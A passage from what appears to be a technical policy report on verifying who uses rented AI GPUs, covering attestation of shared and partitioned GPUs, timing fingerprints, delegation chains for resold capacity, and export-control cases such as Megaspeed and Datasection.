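| Arrangement | Account-bound nonce | Tenant-held key | Session record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU, one virtual machine | Links the processor's report and the GPU's report to one challenge | Ties C's key to the virtual machine | Needs the GPU's identifier and the REPORT_ID |
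| Server split among virtual machines | Works for each virtual machine, but CHIP_ID cannot expose a relay to a neighbor | Tells virtual machines apart if they have different keys | Must pair each GPU with a REPORT_ID |
| MIG partitions | The GPU signs the nonce but identifies only the whole device | Tells virtual machines apart, but not which partition each one uses | Also needs the partition's number and size |
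| Time-shared virtual GPUs | Does not show whose turn it was | Tells virtual machines apart, but not their turns | Needs the schedule from the host's software |
| Many users in one virtual machine | Marks the account behind the virtual machine | Tells users apart only if they cannot reach one another's keys | Needs login records from the tenant's software |

The tenant-held key works best on a shared accelerator, because each virtual machine or user can have a separate one. It shows that a particular tenant was present, but it does not measure how much of the GPU that tenant used.

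### Seven tenants and one device identifier

Suppose P divides a GPU among seven tenants, each with a confidential virtual machine on the same AMD server. A sends each tenant a different account-bound nonce and gets back seven valid GPU reports. All seven contain the same device identifier, and they would look no different if one tenant had answered all seven nonces.

Adding the partition's number to the nonce would not help, because the GPU signs any nonce without checking what it means. The verifier needs three further pieces of evidence:

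- **A processor report from each virtual machine.** Seven different REPORT_IDs show that seven virtual machines exist. The verifier has to trust AMD's firmware for this.
- **A certified key for each tenant.** This connects the virtual machines to seven accounts. It depends on A's identity checks and on the tenants not lending their keys.
- **A signed list of which virtual machine has which partition.** Without the list, one tenant could be using all seven partitions while the other six virtual machines did nothing except answer challenges.

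P's host software could sign the list, since it sets up the partitions, but a regulator investigating P would then have to trust P. A small program in a separate confidential virtual machine could sign it instead, and the verifier could check the program's measurement. But if the program got the assignments only from the host, the regulator would still have to trust P for their accuracy.

The GPU's firmware would be a better signer. If each partition had its own encrypted session, as CENSUS expects, the firmware would know which public value Yⱼ the driver had used to set up the session with partition j. NVIDIA could add a report that covers

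(device identifier, j, size of partition j, Yⱼ, Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ is the nonce for tenant j. That tenant's software would put Nⱼ in the first half of REPORT_DATA and H(Kⱼ, Yⱼ) in the second, where Kⱼ is the tenant's public key. The two reports would then share both the nonce and the session's public value, so the verifier could follow the links from the partition to the session, the virtual machine and the key.

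With this, the verifier would no longer have to trust P's host software. It would still depend on NVIDIA's firmware to separate the partitions correctly, on AMD's firmware, and on the measured software in the virtual machine to report the Yⱼ of its own session. No current NVIDIA report appears to contain these fields.

A regulator needs to know the size of each partition to measure a company's computing power. The November 2026 export rule's threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If every partition had a seventh of a GPU's speed, a company would need about 5,300 partitions to reach it. A regulator who counted each session record as a whole GPU would think the company had reached the threshold at 760 partitions, which have the computing power of only about 109 GPUs. A regulator who counted only device identifiers could also get the wrong total, because those 760 partitions might all be on different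 GPUs or might fill 109 of them.

### Recognizing a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs are not in confidential mode, because P has divided them or because that GPU model does not support it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers tenants another way to recognize a physical GPU, by measuring how long it takes to read memory. A GPU contains many small processing units, and some are farther from a given part of the memory than others. The pattern of delays is the GPU's fingerprint.

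The tenant's test program runs on every processing unit. The units take turns so they do not disturb one another. Each times a chain of memory reads in which every read depends on the one before. The program summarizes the results and puts hashes of the summary, the raw data, its own code and its settings into a certificate. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

The experiments used five rented GPUs. The researchers tested the stability of an RTX 5090's fingerprint over six hours and compared that GPU with an RTX PRO 6000. The two chips gave 358 patterns, one for each processing unit. After the researchers removed differences in overall speed, a simple classifier matched every pattern to the correct GPU.

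The two GPUs are different products, which makes that result less impressive. The paper acknowledges this and relies on earlier research for the claim that fingerprints can separate two GPUs of the same model. Separating identical models is what matters for C's server, because all eight of its GPUs are the same model and P could swap one for another.

The method is more convincing as a check on which model P has supplied. A V100's memory behaved as a single unit. An H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's memory took 31 extra clock cycles. A B200's fell into two groups of 74, and the extra delay was 30 cycles. A provider that billed for a B200 and delivered a V100 would have trouble imitating the B200's pattern.

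The certificate can also include evidence of location. A signal in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds the speed of light, so a computer that answers within 0.79 milliseconds can be at most 79 km away. For the B200, 169 measuring stations around the world sent probes. The researchers discarded one station's result because its time was physically impossible. Results from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. A host can add delay but cannot make signals travel faster, so a slow answer does not show that a machine is far away.

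Combining the fingerprint with the location test does not seem to rule out relays, although the paper argues that it does because a computer elsewhere could not reproduce the GPU's pattern. The stations time the reply from a network port, while the fingerprint comes from a separate program that takes about 2.5 seconds on a B200. P could place an ordinary computer in an approved city to answer the stations and forward the GPU work to a machine abroad. Both tests would pass, but the location test would have measured the ordinary computer instead of the GPU.

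On a shared GPU, the test program makes its own processing units take turns, but it cannot stop other tenants from using the memory at the same time and disturbing the measurements. A tenant with one MIG partition would see only part of the chip. The paper did not study GPUs with several tenants. Even if the method worked on them, all seven tenants in the example would be measuring the same chip, and the fingerprint would not show who made the measurement.

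The method is also designed to protect an honest tenant from a dishonest provider. No chip signs the measurements, so a regulator who suspects C has no assurance that C ran the test. C could add a little random variation to old measurements and submit them as new.

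## Resold and sublet computing capacity

When seven tenants share a partitioned GPU, P has an account for each of them. But if reseller R rents the machine and sublets it, P may have only R's account, however many companies use the machine. Even if P has checked R perfectly, it may never have heard of U, the end user.

Much of this business is ordinary. A reseller may bill in local currency, provide phone support in the customer's language, or buy a year of capacity and rent it out by the week to companies too small to commit for longer. Whether the evidence includes U's name depends on what R sells.

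### Four ways to pass capacity on

In the simplest case, R sublets the whole eight-GPU server to U. U installs its own software and can create a key inside the machine, as C did. But if R's account is the only one that A has verified, A's nonces contain R's pseudonym and A's certificates name R. R may also acquire some of P's powers. If R runs the hypervisor and gives U a virtual machine, R fills in HOST_DATA and can move GPUs between virtual machines, so the verifier has two operators to worry about.

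R may instead run a marketplace, where machine owners offer capacity and customers rent it, sometimes by the hour. P could be a small company that has a dozen servers and receives only an order number from R. U can hold a key if it can start its own confidential virtual machine, but if R's software starts the jobs, that software probably holds the key.

With a managed service, U never logs in to the machine. R runs its own software on P's server and sells the results, such as answers from an AI model. Every mark accurately names R but leaves out U. Whether U counts as a user of the chips depends on the rule. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only ready-made models, but include those that let customers decide what the hardware does. A company that uploads its own code to such a service and trains on 800 GPUs for a month can do most of what a tenant can.

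Finally, C may let a sister company or an outsider use its account without being a reseller. A sister company may be restricted even though P has already checked the parent. Under the wording of the November 2026 export rule, a subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai is restricted even if its parent is in Tokyo.

| Form | Whom P knows | Who holds the key | Name behind the nonce | Name behind the key | Name in the session record |
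|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine sublet | R | U, if R allows it | R | R, unless someone certifies U's key | R |
| Marketplace | R | U or R's software | R, unless A has verified U | U or R, depending on who holds it | R, in many short entries |
| Managed service | R | R | R | R | R |
| Shared account | C | C | C | C | C |

### A chain of signed delegations

The main repair is for each party to vouch for the next. A delegation is a signed statement in which one party names another party's public key and allows its holder to use certain machines for a certain time. For the sublet server, the chain could work like this:

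1. P verifies R and signs D₁, which contains R's public key, the identifiers of the nine chips, the dates of the lease and permission to sublet once.
2. R verifies U and signs D₂, which contains U's name and public key, a hash of D₁, the same nine identifiers, and dates that fall within R's lease.
3. U's software on the server creates a new key pair with public half K. U signs D₃, which contains K and a hash of D₂.
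4. The software collects the nine attestation reports in the same way as C's did, and the processor's report again contains a hash that covers K.

In symbols, with the signer before the semicolon,

D₁ = Sign(P; K_R, chips, dates, limit)
D₂ = Sign(R; U, K_U, H(D₁), chips, dates)
D₃ = Sign(U; K, H(D₂))

The verifier checks the three signatures and the two hashes, compares the chip identifiers with those in the reports, and confirms that the processor signed a hash containing K. If A has verified U, it can also compute the nonce from U's pseudonym instead of R's. Session records need one more field, a hash of D₂, so that an investigator can trace any minute of the lease to U. At 32 bytes a record, this field adds less than 0.4 MB a day for the whole server.

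A valid chain proves that the holder of R's key authorised the holder of U's key to use these chips on these dates, and that the holder of U's key approved K. The processor's report shows that software on the server submitted K. R cannot later deny having named U, and P cannot deny having allowed R to sublet. If P ends R's lease early and revokes D₁, verifiers will also reject D₂ and D₃.

The chain does not prove that R examined U properly, or that U kept the server for itself. U could rent the server to a fourth company and sign on that company's behalf, just as C could sign for D.

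The bigger weakness is that R can put its own name and a second key of its own in D₂, then have its software sign for every customer. The signatures verify, the hashes match, and the chain ends at R. The verifier has no reason to reject this chain, because a reseller that uses a server itself produces exactly the same one. R may sign for everyone this way without meaning to hide anyone, since most customers of a managed service have no keys, and one key is easier to manage than a thousand.

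R could also create a key pair for each customer and keep all the private keys. The chain would then contain U's name even though U never took part. A can prevent this by verifying U directly and sending U a challenge to sign. Verifiers can then refuse any D₂ whose key lacks A's certificate.

That still doesn't stop R from leaving U out. A regulator could require whoever is last in the chain to sign a statement that it is the end user. To hide U, R would then have to sign a false statement, which a prosecutor could use against it. The regulator could also investigate resellers whose statements are implausible.

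### Three checks in a row

Each extra link adds an identity check that can go wrong. Suppose a second reseller, S, rents from R and lets to U. P checks R, R checks S, and S checks U. If each check is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86%. Roughly one chain in seven would contain a wrong identity. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each check would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

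The 95% is only an illustration, and real errors would not be independent. If all three companies rely on the same unreliable company register, their mistakes will tend to coincide. More chains would then be entirely correct than the formula predicts, but a later check would be less likely to catch an earlier mistake. Errors also aren't random when a customer is trying to hide, because they can look for the least careful reseller. The accuracy of the worst reseller in the market may therefore matter most to a regulator.

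### Three cases of remote use

In the clearest case, the provider knew its customer. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health, had access to 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs operated by a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The operator, the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, bought 32 racks of servers for about $100 million after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China", but Tom's Hardware reports that they are in Indonesia and that INF Tech uses them remotely.

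Tom's Hardware describes the arrangement as legal. If so, better binding would not have changed the outcome. A nonce or key identifying INF Tech would have repeated what was already in Indosat's contract, and a regulator would have had no grounds to stop the rental.

The law was not entirely settled, however. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, but did not require bona fide data-center operators to shut down. The November rule has since changed the law. Even if the 2,300 chips were only as fast as H100s, their combined computing power would be three times the rule's licensing threshold.

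A second case has a real intermediary. The Japanese company Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell processors. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* reports that the Financial Times's sources identified the customer as the Chinese internet company Tencent, which dealt with Datasection "via a third party". According to Webull, Datasection owned the chips and kept them in a data center near Osaka. Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny that Tencent was a client, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

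If the third party was the account holder, an account-bound nonce or an ordinary session record would have identified it. A delegation chain ending in a key that A had certified for Tencent would have identified Tencent. Datasection may have learned nothing new, since its chief executive's answer leaves open that he already knew. A regulator would have gained more, because it could have asked for signed evidence instead of relying on a newspaper's unnamed sources. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese AI companies legally rented NVIDIA chips abroad. Delegation chains would have answered part of that question, but they would not have made the rentals unlawful.

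In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had routed restricted NVIDIA chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of NVIDIA hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry, which amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centers abroad, was a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million each. Reuters could not tell from the records who had used that computing power or whether Chinese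 companies had accessed it remotely, and it found no evidence in them that hardware had reached China.

The US government put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes Apex's listing.

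A tenant-held key would have identified Apex, which Megaspeed already knew. Thairath Online had openly described Alibaba as a Megaspeed client when US rules still permitted such rentals. The missing information was who ran the jobs. A delegation from Apex to that end user would have identified it to both Megaspeed and a regulator, if Apex named it truthfully. Session records could also have shown which chips were answering challenges during the rental, but not which country they were in.

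### Contracts and bans

A seller can write conditions into its contracts without waiting for new cryptography. In November 2026, NVIDIA told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month, after the new export rule, chip sellers told specialised AI cloud companies that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

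Both conditions depend on knowing who the customers are. Suppose P earns 40% of its revenue from openly Chinese customers and 60% from a reseller in Singapore. P appears to meet the 51% condition. But if a third of the reseller's business is with Chinese companies, the true non-Chinese share is 40%, and P fails without knowing it. A total ban is simpler to state, but P still has to know who the reseller's customers are to tell whether anyone has broken it.

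Under the contract, the seller can require access to the reseller's records and stop deliveries after a breach. For a company that only rents out NVIDIA chips, losing its supply could be worse than a fine.

P could also forbid subletting, making it a breach for anyone other than R to use the machine. This would prevent long chains of subletting, but it would also shut out honest resellers and the small customers who depend on them. The ban would also have to define subletting, since a managed service lets other people use the machine in some sense. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt similar rules, and a ban by only a few providers could have the same effect.

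A milder rule would allow subletting above a certain size only if R names U beforehand. The January 2026 US policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already requires something similar. Applicants for an export licence must list remote end users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A regulator with delegation chains could compare them with such a list, but would still miss any user named in neither.

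### Audits, networks and payments

Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that NVIDIA asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. An auditor can establish this by visiting a reseller and counting its servers, but the count doesn't show who logs in to them.

In a statement dated 23 December 2025, Megaspeed said in its defence that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and NVIDIA had inspected or reviewed it several times over six months and found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews, US investigators had asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the following month.

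A visit is much better at finding missing hardware. In early 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing NVIDIA chips. They found empty server racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). A delegation chain could not have shown that the GPUs were missing. Missing session records might have prompted questions earlier, if someone had been expecting regular reports from those GPUs.

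To find undisclosed subletting, an auditor would have to read R's contracts and invoices and compare them with its login records for days chosen at random. Staff may be an even better source, because a reseller's sales and support teams usually know who its customers are. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for many kinds of claims about AI.

Financial records can reveal connections that cannot be learned from a chip. Malaysian company records show that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex, an Alibaba company, in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The pledge was still active in November 2026. Anyone checking Speedmatrix could have learned that an Alibaba company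 had a claim on its equipment, although a pledge does not show who used the equipment. If somebody else deposited a similar amount in R's account just before each of R's payments, that would be another clue, though normally only R's bank would see it.

Network data is easier for P to collect. If R says it serves hospitals in Singapore but nearly all its logins come from another country, P has reason to ask why. The explanation may be innocent, since employees travel and companies often send their traffic through an office abroad.

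Such patterns also produce false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 reseller accounts were hiding an end user, a test that flags 80% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980 would flag 16 accounts with hidden end users and 49 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged resellers would have done nothing wrong, so P should treat a flag as a reason to ask for documents, not as grounds to close the account.

### What resellers stand to lose

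Resellers would do much of the work of running a delegation chain. They would have to check each customer, issue and revoke delegations, and help people who lose their keys. A $100 identity check is trivial for a customer with 100 servers, but could cost more than the whole bill of a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon. A size threshold would spare the student, but to enforce it, someone would have to add up what each customer rents from different resellers, which is impossible if every reseller keeps its customers' names to itself.

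Resellers have good reason to hide their customers' names from P. Their customer list may be their most valuable asset, and P could use the names in the delegations to offer those customers a lower price directly. U may also want to keep a large rental secret from its own competitors.

The chain can protect some of this information. D₂ could contain a pseudonym certified by A, along with U's name encrypted for a regulator. P could then confirm that A had checked the customer, and count the customer's chips, without learning who the customer is. R would hide its customer list from P but not from A, so A should not sell computing capacity itself. As with anonymous credentials, though, P's duty to investigate its customers may rule out this arrangement.
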